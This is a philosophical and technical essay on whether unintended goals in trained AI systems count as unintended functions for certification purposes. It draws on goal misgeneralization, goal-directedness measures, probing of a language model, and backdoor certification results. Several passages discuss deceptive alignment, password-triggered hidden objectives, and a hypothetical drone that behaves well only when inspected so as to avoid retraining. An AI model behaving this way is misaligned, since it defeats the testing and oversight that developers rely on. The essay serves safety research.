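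On this account, evidence for a goal has to come from inside the network. An investigator would need to find the represented objective and the process that compares options, then show that the comparison determines what the system does. Behaviour alone can only suggest where to look. Hubinger and colleagues also define a "behavioral objective", which is what a system's behaviour appears to optimize, but they note that even a brick has one if "behave like a brick" counts as an objective.

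"Unintended" is more complicated here because things can go wrong in several places. The developers may not have wanted an optimizer at all. They may have wanted one but chosen a reward that does not match their wishes, so a network that pursues the reward has an unintended goal. Or the reward may be right but the network may have acquired a different objective, as in the maze. The van-seeking drone, if it is an optimizer, is another example of this last case. Such systems are worrying because they might coherently pursue an objective, but Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for this.

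### A thermostat, a chess program and an agent that always moves right

Simple machines illustrate how much these accounts differ. The table includes two chess-playing machines that make the same moves, one by looking ahead and the other by looking up answers.

| System | Dispositional account | Intentional stance | Internal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Partly | Adds little to a simpler description | No |
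| Chess program that looks ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored table of the same moves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent that always moves right | Only if nothing is in its way | Adds nothing to a simpler description | No |

A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after a cold night or an open window, so it copes with varied starting points, but it doesn't cope with obstacles. If the boiler fails, it has no other way to warm the room, and if someone holds a candle under its sensor, it will let the room freeze. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes variety the test for attributing a goal. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to many sights and smells, and no single mechanism covers just those cases, so only the goal unifies them, whereas one mechanism already explains a thermostat's actions.

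Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat wants the room warmer, but he regards it as the most degenerate case worth discussing. An engineer who knows that the switch closes below 20 degrees can predict everything the thermostat does. Dennett then imagines improving the device so that it can detect shivering occupants, hear complaints, use some geography, choose fuel, find the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, the goal explains more of the device's behavior than the rule about the switch did. On the internal account, even the plain thermostat has something like an objective, since it compares the room's temperature with a stored setting. But it has one fixed response to each result of the comparison and no options to search through, so it isn't an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one.

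Under all three accounts, the chess program has the goal of winning if it works by looking ahead. It wins from many positions against many opponents, the goal predicts its moves, and it compares possible moves by a score. If someone records its choice in every position of a simple endgame and replaces the program with the resulting table, the moves stay the same. The table therefore still has the goal under the dispositional account and the intentional stance, but not under the internal account, because the search took place earlier, in another machine. The collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues studied have a similar history.

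The table of chess moves is the clearest case of disagreement, and the disagreement matters for safety. If people fear harm in situations already covered, the table is as dangerous as the program. But a program that looks ahead can also handle an unfamiliar position, for which the table has no entry. People who fear competent action in situations nobody prepared for therefore need to know whether the system works out its actions as it goes.

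An agent that always moves right reaches the right-hand end of an empty corridor from any starting point. A tester who varied only the starting point might conclude that the agent had the goal of being there. Adding a wall with a gap one square up would show that it doesn't, because the agent would push against the wall for ever. The intentional stance doesn't support attributing the goal, since "it moves right" predicts what the agent does in the empty corridor equally well and more simply, and the goal wrongly predicts that the agent will go through the gap when the wall is there.

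### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimizing some utility function. A utility function *U* assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

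To compare the hypothesis with behaviour, they need to know what a system optimizing *U* would do, and they don't want to assume that it would be perfect at it. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they therefore take the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. "Random" here means having the highest entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable choices are. Call the resulting set of policies *M*(*U*). It contains one model for every level of competence, from always failing through choosing at random to always succeeding. The score of a policy π is then:

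MEG(π, *U*) = the maximum, over all π′ in *M*(*U*), of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

In this formula, *s* is the information available at a decision, *d* is the option the system takes, and *n* is the number of options. The term π′(*d* | *s*) is the probability that the model policy gave to that option, and 1/*n* is the probability that a blind guess would have given it. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The score therefore measures how much better the best-fitting model in *M*(*U*) predicts the system's decisions than blind guessing does.

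MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and then makes one move. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model does too, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. A blind guess gives log 0.5, about −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

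A score of zero means that no model of a system optimizing *U*, at any level of competence, predicts the decisions better than blind guessing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this happens when the system chooses uniformly at random, and also when nothing it does can affect *U*. In the step-by-step decision problems their algorithms cover, it also happens whenever the system gets exactly the average utility that random choice would get. The models in *M*(*U*) for these problems form a scale with random choice in the middle, and accuracy along the scale has a single peak. The slope of accuracy at any point is the system's average utility minus the model's. For such a system, the slope is zero at random choice, so accuracy peaks there and the score is zero.

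A mouse that always moves right, for example, gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so it scores zero for the goal of getting cheese even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. If *U* rewards being on the right, the same mouse scores 0.69. This test is easier to pass than the one in Dennett's reply about the lectern, because it compares the goal with random guessing rather than with the simplest rival description. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that in the extreme case, where the choice of *U* is flexible enough, any system that acts without randomness gets the top score for a goal defined over its own actions. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model for goals about the text it outputs.

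To see how the measure handles a hidden objective, suppose the drone only has to choose between left and right. In the training streets, the pad and van are on the same side and the drone always goes there, so it scores 0.69 for both "parcel on the pad" and "parcel by the van". In new streets where the two positions are unrelated, the van score stays at 0.69 and the pad score drops to zero. If the van is always on the opposite side from the pad, the pad score returns to 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for reliably avoiding an outcome as for reliably seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-chance results a minus sign would fix this. The more serious limit is that a perfect score for the intended goal in the training streets is not evidence against an unintended one.

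Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object more broadly, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that a measure of goal-directedness has no general way to choose how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that scores for it only show how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues found support for the concern about description when they trained agents to reach a goal region in a small grid and made the region larger. As the task became easier, the score for the true reward fell, but the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the agents always went to the nearest squares of the region and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower goal.

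The objection is strong against anyone who wants to name *the* goal of a system, but weaker against Dennett, who can accept that interests guide the choice of description and still hold that how well each description succeeds is a matter of fact. For the drone, "vans", "large vehicles" and "patches of shade" would all predict equally well until someone found streets where their predictions differed. A developer can know that none of them is the pad without settling which is right.

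### A language model in a grid world

Behavioural scores also don't separate what a system pursues from what it can do. An agent that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be mistaken about its location. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining behaviour and internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from open floor to mazes. The model attempted ten grids of each size and wall density, ten times each.

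The model made more wrong moves as grids became larger and denser, with accuracy falling to about 67% in full mazes. It performed equally well when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed a grid, or swapped its start and goal. This consistency is the kind of evidence that is needed under the dispositional account, and it rules out an agent that merely favours one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

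Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to find out how the model represented the grid. Probes are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. The better probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They located walls imprecisely but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then checked each move against both the decoded map and the real one, much as Stalnaker's definition would require. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

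That is plausible, but the evidence is modest. One or two of the four directions are usually optimal on any map, so some wrong moves will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the model's choices matched the real grid slightly more often (about 87%) than the decoded map (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking a single best position for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. Agreement with the decoded map rises when they allow several candidate positions, but it would for almost any agent.

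They also found some evidence of plans. From activations recorded just before the first move, another probe predicted that move 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. From activations recorded before the model had reasoned about the problem, the probe predicted the first five moves exactly in 7% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the model's choice changed only if they did so at every layer at once. They leave open whether the information the probes found causes the model's choices. For the internal account, this is evidence that the model represents roughly where the goal is and something about its own next steps, but nobody has shown that it selects moves by searching for ones that score well.

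The researchers in this study intended the model's goal and wrote it into the prompt. The nearest thing to an unintended goal appeared when they left a key in the grid but removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and only one had a key on it, the model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

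Whether "collect keys" is a goal of this model depends on the account of goals. The evidence for it is weak on the dispositional account, because the model ignored the useless key in most runs. It is stronger on the intentional stance, because attributing the goal helps predict which wrong moves the model will make and which of two equal paths it will take. The question is open on the internal account, because the map probes had categories for walls, floor, agent, goal and padding, but not for keys.

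## The argument that every unintended goal is an unintended function

The case for calling every unintended goal an unintended function doesn't depend on which account of goals is right. A goal may be a tendency, a good way of predicting a system, or an objective stored in the network. Whichever it is, people worry about it because of what the model will do, and an engineer can compare what a model does with its requirements. In its strongest form the argument has three premises:

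1. A trained model with fixed weights is a mapping from inputs to outputs, or to probabilities over outputs.
2. An unintended goal that matters for safety changes the output on at least one possible input.
3. Any output that no requirement calls for is an unintended function.

The conclusion is that every unintended goal that matters for safety is an unintended function, but the premises establish only that such a goal brings an unintended function with it. To show that the goal is itself a function, a supporter has to treat the whole pattern of changed outputs as one function, so that "leaves the parcel by the van whenever the van and the pad are apart" names a single thing the drone does. People who put goals and functions in different categories reject this way of counting functions.

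### A corridor with five cells

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a coin in one of them. At each step it moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is if an end wall blocks it. Its developers want it to go to the coin. There are 5 × 4 = 20 situations in which it is not already on the coin, and the developers test only the four with the coin in cell 5. The table shows where the policies "go to the coin" and "go right" agree.

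| | Agent in 1 | Agent in 2 | Agent in 3 | Agent in 4 | Agent in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in 5 (tested) | agree | agree | agree | agree | – |
| Coin in 4 | agree | agree | agree | – | **differ** |
| Coin in 3 | agree | agree | – | **differ** | **differ** |
| Coin in 2 | agree | – | **differ** | **differ** | **differ** |
| Coin in 1 | – | **differ** | **differ** | **differ** | **differ** |

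The two policies agree in all four tests and disagree in 10 of the 16 untested situations. If a policy assigns one fixed action to each situation, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. Passing the tests fixes four of the actions and leaves 16 open, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies pass every test. One of these is the intended policy, and the other 65,535 differ from it in at least one untested situation. In this corridor, any such difference makes the agent miss the coin from some starting cell, because an agent that steps away from the coin in one cell will do so every time it returns there.

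The corridor simplifies a well-known experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were trained with the coin in a fixed place and navigated competently to the wrong spot when it was elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) points out that on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, a reward for getting the coin equals a reward for reaching the right, so the two lead to the same policy. An agent trained this way got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline that cycled randomly through three rightward moves got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent was mostly running into coins on its way right.

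"Go right" is one of the 65,535 faulty policies, and by the argument above, its ten wrong moves make it an unintended function. The other 65,534 are unintended functions too, but most of them look nothing like a goal, so there are far more unintended functions than unintended goals. For example, one of these other policies goes to the coin in 19 situations and steps the wrong way only when it is in cell 4 and the coin is in cell 2.

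### Memory, tools and chance

A mapping from the current situation to an action doesn't describe an agent that keeps notes, searches the web or remembers an earlier conversation. The usual reply is to count the whole history as the input. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a history as the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a policy as a rule that gives each action a probability after each history. A search result or a note that the agent reads back from a file is then one more observation in the history.

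This saves the premise but greatly increases the number of inputs. Suppose the corridor agent remembers only the cell it just came from. It can then face 52 different inputs, 20 at the start of a run and 32 after a move. In tests with the coin in cell 5, an agent that heads straight for the coin from each starting cell meets only seven of these inputs. The tests don't check what it does on the other 45, so about 35 trillion policies (2⁴⁵) would make the right move at every step of the tests.

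Santos-Grueiro also lets the policy depend on any signal that tends to accompany testing. Suppose the testers switch on a lamp to see the corridor. The policy "go to the coin if the lamp is on, otherwise go right" passes even if they try all 20 positions, because the lamp doubles the number of inputs and they have tried only the half with the lamp on.

Chance is harder for the argument to handle. As Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a language model with fixed weights may answer the same input differently each time, because it picks its words at random from a set of probabilities. The premise allows for this by mapping inputs to probabilities. But a language model typically gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so it has some chance of producing almost any text. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unwanted answer counts as an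 unintended function, practically every language model has practically every unintended function. An engineer could avoid this only by writing requirements that state how often each kind of bad answer may occur.

### Goals that never change an output

Two goals can differ without ever leading to different actions. In the corridor, "keep moving right" and "be in cell 5" give the same move in all 20 situations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when a method infers a reward function from data such as expert demonstrations, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that an agent can reach every state and notes that any unreachable state can be removed.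 In that framework, goals that differ only in unreachable states are the same goal.

Suppose the delivery firm bolts every landing pad to the side of a van. The van-seeking drone then delivers every parcel correctly. It still tends to bring parcels to vans, so it has an unintended goal by the working definition, but it never produces an output that the requirements don't call for. The qualifier "that matters for safety" excludes this drone from the argument, which is reasonable as long as the pads stay attached to the vans. But the argument then covers only some unintended goals, and its premise becomes close to true by definition if a goal matters only when it changes an output.

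A supporter could answer that the input only has to be possible. A tester can show the network a picture of a van without a pad, even if no such van exists. The argument would then cover the drone again, but it would also have to count every other input the network accepts, including images of pure static, and nobody has a view about what the drone should do when it sees static.

A harder case is the earlier drone network in which an internal change cancels the steering towards vans without removing it. If the cancelling works on every input, this network computes the same mapping as a good one. The developers still have a reason to care about the difference, since later training could undo the cancelling. Anyone who thinks that the network still has the goal must accept that an unintended goal can matter for safety without changing any output, and therefore reject the premise. To keep the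 premise, a defender of the argument must deny that the network has the goal, as Handfield and Bird's view of rule-followers would suggest. Counting future training as one more input won't help, because the argument assumes that the weights are fixed.

### Where the requirements are silent

The premise counts any output that no requirement calls for as an unintended function. This is the broadest of the readings used in certification, the one about behaviour. Certification practice gives the premise some support. Zietsman notes that extraneous code is a certification finding under DO-178C even if it works correctly. EASA's guidance on machine learning lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges. The first version of that list, quoted in NASA slides, used "unintended function" instead, so EASA apparently saw little difference between the two terms.

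The argument has trouble with situations outside the defined domain. Suppose the only requirement for the corridor agent is "when the coin is in cell 5, move towards it". No requirement calls for moving either right or towards the coin in the other 16 situations. If the engineer counts any behaviour that no requirement calls for as an unintended function, all 65,536 policies that pass the tests have unintended functions, including the one the developers wanted. If the engineer instead disregards everything outside the domain, none of these policies has an unintended function, including "go right". Neither rule singles out the agent with the wrong goal.

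The obvious repair is to require the agent to move towards the coin in every situation. That single requirement covers all 20 situations, and "go right" violates it in ten of them. This works whenever somebody can write such a requirement. Christensen and colleagues had a nearly ideal case, since they required their collision-avoidance networks to match a table of right answers at every point of a grid. The vertical version, which advises pilots to climb or descend, uses nine networks with 4,053,465 grid points each, and they checked every point. They trained and tested on the same data, because the networks only had to reproduce a known table. If one of these networks had a hidden objective that changed a single piece of advice on the grid, the check would find the error and a stored correction would override it, even if nobody knew that a goal was involved.

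General-purpose assistants are at the other extreme. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about the values and behaviour it wants from them. In it, Askell and Carlsmith say that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" and that they generally prefer to cultivate good judgement. They also expect the document to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases". Suppose a user asks for a limerick about a tax return. Nothing in the document calls for the particular limerick the model writes, so on a literal reading the limerick is an unintended function, as is nearly everything else the model produces. On a more generous reading, the general aim of being helpful calls for any helpful limerick, but then an engineer has to judge what is helpful before saying whether a function is unintended.

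People and models make such judgements differently. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. They collected answers from twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. They also had three language models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification.

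On a sample of 1,000 requests where the five models disagreed sharply, most of the judges passed all five answers about 18% of the time, so the specification evidently allowed very different replies. They flagged all five about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found principles that contradicted each other or were open to several interpretations. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. These requests were unusually difficult by design, and human judges might have agreed more often. But where a specification permits opposite answers, or forbids every answer, comparing a model's output with it can't show whether the model has the wrong goal.

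A supporter might replace "no requirement calls for" with "the developers did not want". The argument then works for assistants too, but only because it now uses "unintended" in the sense alignment researchers do. Only the word "function" still comes from certification.

### What the conclusion buys

If the argument succeeds for a system with good requirements, a verifier can use mathematics about functions without first settling what a goal is. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves cooperatively when it detects cues that it is in training and uncooperatively when those cues are missing. The paper treats the cooperative model as a function *f* and the deceptive one as a function *f*\* that agrees with *f* except on rare inputs.

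They then study a game in which an attacker chooses *f* and chance picks a trigger input. The attacker builds an *f*\* that differs from *f* at the trigger but on at most a small share ε of all inputs. A defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which. A defender with unlimited computing power can be nearly certain of winning only when ε is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For all the corridor policies together, *d* is 20, but for "go to the coin" and "go right" alone it is 1. The fewer functions the attacker can choose from, the easier the defence tends to be. If the defender's computing power is realistically limited and certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no detection method works in general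 for Boolean circuits of moderate size.

Christiano and colleagues point out a flaw in the analogy. The attacker's method must work for a random trigger, while the rare inputs in a deceptively aligned model would depend on the network's design and training data. Real developers also have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can examine the whole training process.

The conclusion also has a drawback. To rule out every unintended function, a verifier has to rule out every wrong mapping, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, calculated how many labelled examples this takes. A labelled example is an input paired with its right answer. A set of examples is a certificate if the target function is the only one in a given class that fits them all. In the corridor, if the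 only candidates are "go to the coin", "go right" and "go left", two examples are enough, one with the coin on each side of the agent. If all 1,048,576 policies are candidates, a certificate needs all 20 situations, because for each situation some policy goes wrong only there.

Their theorem shows that adding one gate can make an easy class hard. The class consists of threshold circuits with at most *s* gates and a fixed depth of at least two layers, which take strings of *n* bits and answer yes or no. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, much like a simple neuron. If the circuits are allowed one more gate, then for every function that the smaller circuits can compute, a certificate against the enlarged class needs at least 2ᵗ examples, where *t* can be any whole number from 1 to *n*.

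The proof is short:

- Pick *t* of the input bits. Their possible settings divide the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks.
- For each block, use the extra gate to detect it and force a wrong answer somewhere inside it, leaving the circuit's other answers alone. Call the result a deceiver.
- Each deceiver errs only in its own block, so one example can eliminate at most one deceiver. The tester therefore needs an example from every block.

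When *t* equals *n*, each block is a single input, so the tester has to try every input. For 40-bit inputs, that means about 1.1 trillion examples. Against the smaller class, the number of examples needed for some of the same functions grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same lower bound for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The enlarged transformer has one more attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the input, and six more numbers in the internal representation of each position. The proof covers idealised transformers that work at limited numerical precision, give yes-or-no answers to fixed-length inputs, and have attention heads that average only over the highest-scoring positions. The tester sees only inputs and outputs. The difficulty remains even when a modest number of mistakes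 is tolerated. Tolerating a fixed percentage of mistakes removes it, but one per cent of 2ⁿ inputs is still an enormous number of errors.

They also trained transformers to recognise correct binary addition, with 150 models each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. Every model passed checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers without a mistake. On new pairs set aside for testing, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models made errors. The ten faulty 10-bit models all failed on different inputs. Someone who already knew those inputs could expose all ten models with ten examples, but a tester who sampled at random would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching them all.

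The theorem counts every function that a circuit or network could compute, but training doesn't choose among them at random. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis say that training's biases may restrict which functions arise and so make certification easier than in the worst case, but they leave this open. In their experiment, 106 of the 150 models for 12-bit numbers made no errors on the test set, which suggests that the biases help a good deal. But 40 of the 44 faulty models had no errors in common, so a tester would have had to catch nearly every faulty model separately.

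Biases in training may do more to prevent unintended goals than to prevent scattered errors. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the CoinRun result in which researchers also varied the coin's position during training. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere in the level. Counting the functions that fit the training data would suggest that training on those positions should have had almost no effect on what the agent did when the coin was in the other 80%.

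A verifier who asks which plausible goals fit the evidence may therefore have far fewer candidates to exclude than one who must exclude every wrong mapping. Reclassifying goals as unintended functions replaces the easier task with the harder one. The advantage of asking about goals shrinks when a hidden objective has a narrow trigger. An agent that goes to the coin unless a particular 40-bit password appears differs from the intended agent in the same way as a deceiver, and it is no easier to find for a tester who sees only inputs and outputs.

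## The argument that goals and functions belong to different categories

In the argument from mappings, "leaves the parcel by the van" counts as one more thing the drone does. A critic can object that a goal is not something a system does, and that listing it among the system's functions is a category mistake.

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) illustrates the idea of a category mistake with a foreigner who visits Oxford or Cambridge, sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects to see another institution, but the university is just the way everything on the tour is organized. A child who watches a division's battalions, batteries and squadrons march past, and then asks when the division will appear, makes the same mistake.

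Ryle was attacking the belief that a mind is an extra thing inside the body that operates it. In *Descartes' myth* (1949), the book's opening chapter, he adds that such mistakes make ordinary things seem mysterious. A student who takes the British Constitution for another institution, like the Home Office or the Church of England, will come to think of it as strangely hidden. Someone who takes the Average Taxpayer for a fellow citizen will wonder why nobody ever meets him.

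The critic accuses the engineer of a similar mistake. The engineer lists what the drone does: it plans a route, goes round trees and lowers the parcel. The engineer then adds "it seeks vans" as another function that happens to be hard to find. According to the critic, the goal is how the drone's behaviours fit together, and it seems so well hidden partly because the engineer is looking for it among the functions.

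Calling something a category mistake does not settle much, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* reports that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the term, and that people mostly recognise the mistake from examples such as "the number two is blue". In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett warns that readers often wrongly assume Ryle defined it strictly somewhere. "One of the drone's unintended functions is its goal of reaching vans" may be wrong, but it isn't obvious nonsense, as "the number two is blue" is. The critic therefore needs to point to actual differences between goals and functions, of which four are plausible.

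### Counting

The display's debugging command has one trigger and one response, but the drone's goal leads to any number of behaviours, such as detouring round a tree, correcting for a gust and chasing a moving van. Ryle makes this point about pride, arguing that Jane Austen had to show what the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* did, said, thought and felt in a great many situations to portray her particular pride, because no single reaction amounted to it.

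One behaviour can also fit many goals. Ryle notes that the first ten movements in tying one knot may be the same as the first ten in tying another. *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (Alvarez, 2015) describes someone who gives a patient a lethal overdose because the patient has a painful chronic condition. The act and the reason are the same whether the motive is compassion, with the aim of ending the pain, or greed, with the aim of stopping the cost of care from using up an inheritance.

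But functions relate to behaviours in the same way. In the altitude display example, the single function of showing the altitude covers 50,001 different outputs. One behaviour can also serve different functions, since an increase in engine thrust may serve to prevent a stall or to begin a climb. The contrast therefore separates single behaviours from both goals and functions.

The critic's stronger objection may be that it is unclear how to count unintended functions. Engineers count intended functions by their requirements, and they usually count extra ones by the pieces of code they find. The drone's pursuit of vans has no requirement and perhaps no separate piece of the network, so an engineer listing unintended functions cannot tell whether the detour and the chase are one or two. But this problem isn't specific to goals, because it also arises for a network that shows several wrong altitudes,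 and nobody would say that network has a goal.

### Addition

Ryle tests whether two terms belong to the same category by asking whether one can sensibly join them with "and". A shopper can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. "The drone goes round trees, follows vans that drive off, and seeks vans" sounds similarly odd, because following a van that drives off is part of seeking vans.

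The difference matters in practice to a certification engineer. The debugging command is separate from the display's proper functions, so a programmer can delete it and the display will still work. But the drone's goal is part of how it makes deliveries, since in every training street it reached the pad by heading for the van. If someone removed whatever steers it to vans, it would stop delivering to pads too. The goal is like team spirit in Ryle's example of a newcomer to cricket, who learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do and then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, so a bowler who bowls keenly is not doing two things.

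This difference matters more to certification than the one about counting. The usual argument that a program has no unintended functions depends on testing every required function and then finding whatever the tests did not exercise. If the unintended goal produces the required behaviour, the tests exercise it too, so this method does not find it.

However, the glove test doesn't prove that goals and functions belong to different categories. "The system lowers the nose, adds thrust and prevents stalls" is just as odd, although every item on that list is a function. It is odd because it lists a whole beside its own parts, which is a mistake with any kind of thing. An unintended function can also lack a separate part to remove. The fault in the small network that shows zero at 12,345 feet is clearly an unintended function, but the network uses the same four units to show the correct altitude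 everywhere else.

Moreover, some unintended goals add to the intended behaviour rather than replacing it. For example, an agent might go to the coin unless a particular password appears, in which case it heads for the exit by any open route. If a developer managed to remove the password-triggered goal, a working agent would remain. The distinction between replacing the intended behaviour and adding to it is useful, but it does not match the distinction between goals and functions.

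### Location

An engineer who finds an extra function can usually point to the part responsible, such as the lines of code behind the display's two buttons. A goal may have no such part. Ryle compares a clown who trips on purpose with a clumsy man who trips by accident, though their movements may look alike. The audience applauds the clown's skill, but a camera cannot record that skill separately because it is not an event, even a hidden one inside the clown's head. Ryle also compares a bird that is flying south with one that is migrating. Their flight may be aerodynamically identical, so someone who examined only its mechanics could not tell which bird was migrating.

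This distinction also has exceptions on both sides. Aviation engineers already deal with unintended behaviour that isn't caused by a faulty part, such as when two computers each meet their requirements but interact badly. A goal does have a location on the account that Hubinger and colleagues favour, because the network contains a representation of its objective.

Ryle would have seen little point in searching for that representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he argued that people often know that a wire conducts electricity, or that an acquaintance is proud, without having discovered any hidden process. Discovering one, he thought, would entitle them only to the predictions and explanations they were already giving. This is persuasive about an acquaintance whose conduct one has watched for years, but much less so about the drone. Developers who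 have seen it only on the training streets cannot yet predict what it will do when the pad and the van are apart, and something they found inside the network might help them do so.

### Response to checking

A goal can lead a system to behave well *because* someone is checking it. A more capable drone might have the goal of getting parcels to vans and the information that its developers retrain any drone that misses a pad. A retrained drone would bring fewer parcels to vans, so the policy that gets the most parcels there in the long run is to use the pads during inspections. The debugging command, by contrast, goes unnoticed during tests only because no tester happens to hold down both buttons. Good behaviour that depends on being checked is not far-fetched for language models, since researchers have measured how often some of them detect that they are in a test.

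In Ryle's knot example, an onlooker who sees the first ten movements may have good grounds for expecting the wrong knot, and Ryle describes feinting as the art of exploiting this. A forgotten debugging command can't feint, although it can mislead a tester.

The best reply is that a system doesn't need a goal to behave differently in tests. The corridor policy "go to the coin if the lamp is on, otherwise go right" behaves perfectly whenever the testers have switched on their lamp, yet it is only a conditional function that a programmer could write in a line or two.

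The critic can answer that the lamp policy responds only to the lamp, so testers could expose it by working in the dark. A system that behaves well in order to avoid retraining would also respond to an inspector on the pavement, an unusually tidy street, or some other clue that nobody has thought of. If the developers left the lamp on all the time, so that it no longer indicated a test, such a system would start to ignore it. This difference is real and worrying, because the developers cannot get rid of it by removing a single clue. But it comes from the open-ended range of clues and responses, which does the most damage in the case of checking.

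### Functions that may never operate

Functions, like goals, are dispositions, meaning that they concern what a system would do. The argument therefore can't be simplified to the claim that a function is something a system does, while a goal is a disposition.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Airbus A321neo XLR describe a protection system that acts directly on the flying controls to keep this angle below the stalling point. A companion function increases thrust when the angle passes a particular value. Airbus has to show that a pilot's manoeuvres cannot cause a stall while the protection is working normally. An individual aircraft might carry passengers for decades without coming near a stall, so its protection might never act in service. The protection would still have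 the function of preventing stalls, just as a glass that never breaks is still fragile.

The FAA's document also shows how engineers deal with a disposition. They write down when it should appear and then create those conditions. For the handling tests, pilots fly straight and in 30-degree banked turns, first with the power off and then with enough power to hold level flight at one and a half times a reference stall speed. The tests must cover every likely combination of positions for the flaps, landing gear and devices for slowing down. In the basic procedure, the pilot pulls back so that the aircraft loses no more than one knot of speed per second, holds the control against its stop until the flight steadies, and then recovers. Further conditions cover ice, gusts and sudden changes of wind. The list of responses is shorter, consisting of limiting the angle and adding thrust.

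Perhaps, then, goals differ from functions in whether anyone can list the trigger conditions and responses in advance. Dennett notes that a bank's dispositions towards a depositor can be listed definitively, and legally must be, but that Ryle was right not to attempt this for a person's vanity or wit. Ryle's example of a careful driver shows why such a list would be incomplete. The driver has not foreseen a runaway donkey and has no plan for one, yet is not unprepared for it. The drone resembles this driver. It will find a way round a crane, a street parade or a fallen branch to reach a van, although no developer has listed these obstacles. The stall protection also copes with gusts that nobody foresaw, but only because a gust changes an angle that engineers had already decided to measure.

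This is the most defensible form of the contrast, and it explains what was right in the other four. An open-ended set of behaviours is hard to count, is unlikely to have a separate, removable part, and can include responses to tests that have not been invented yet.

### A difference of degree

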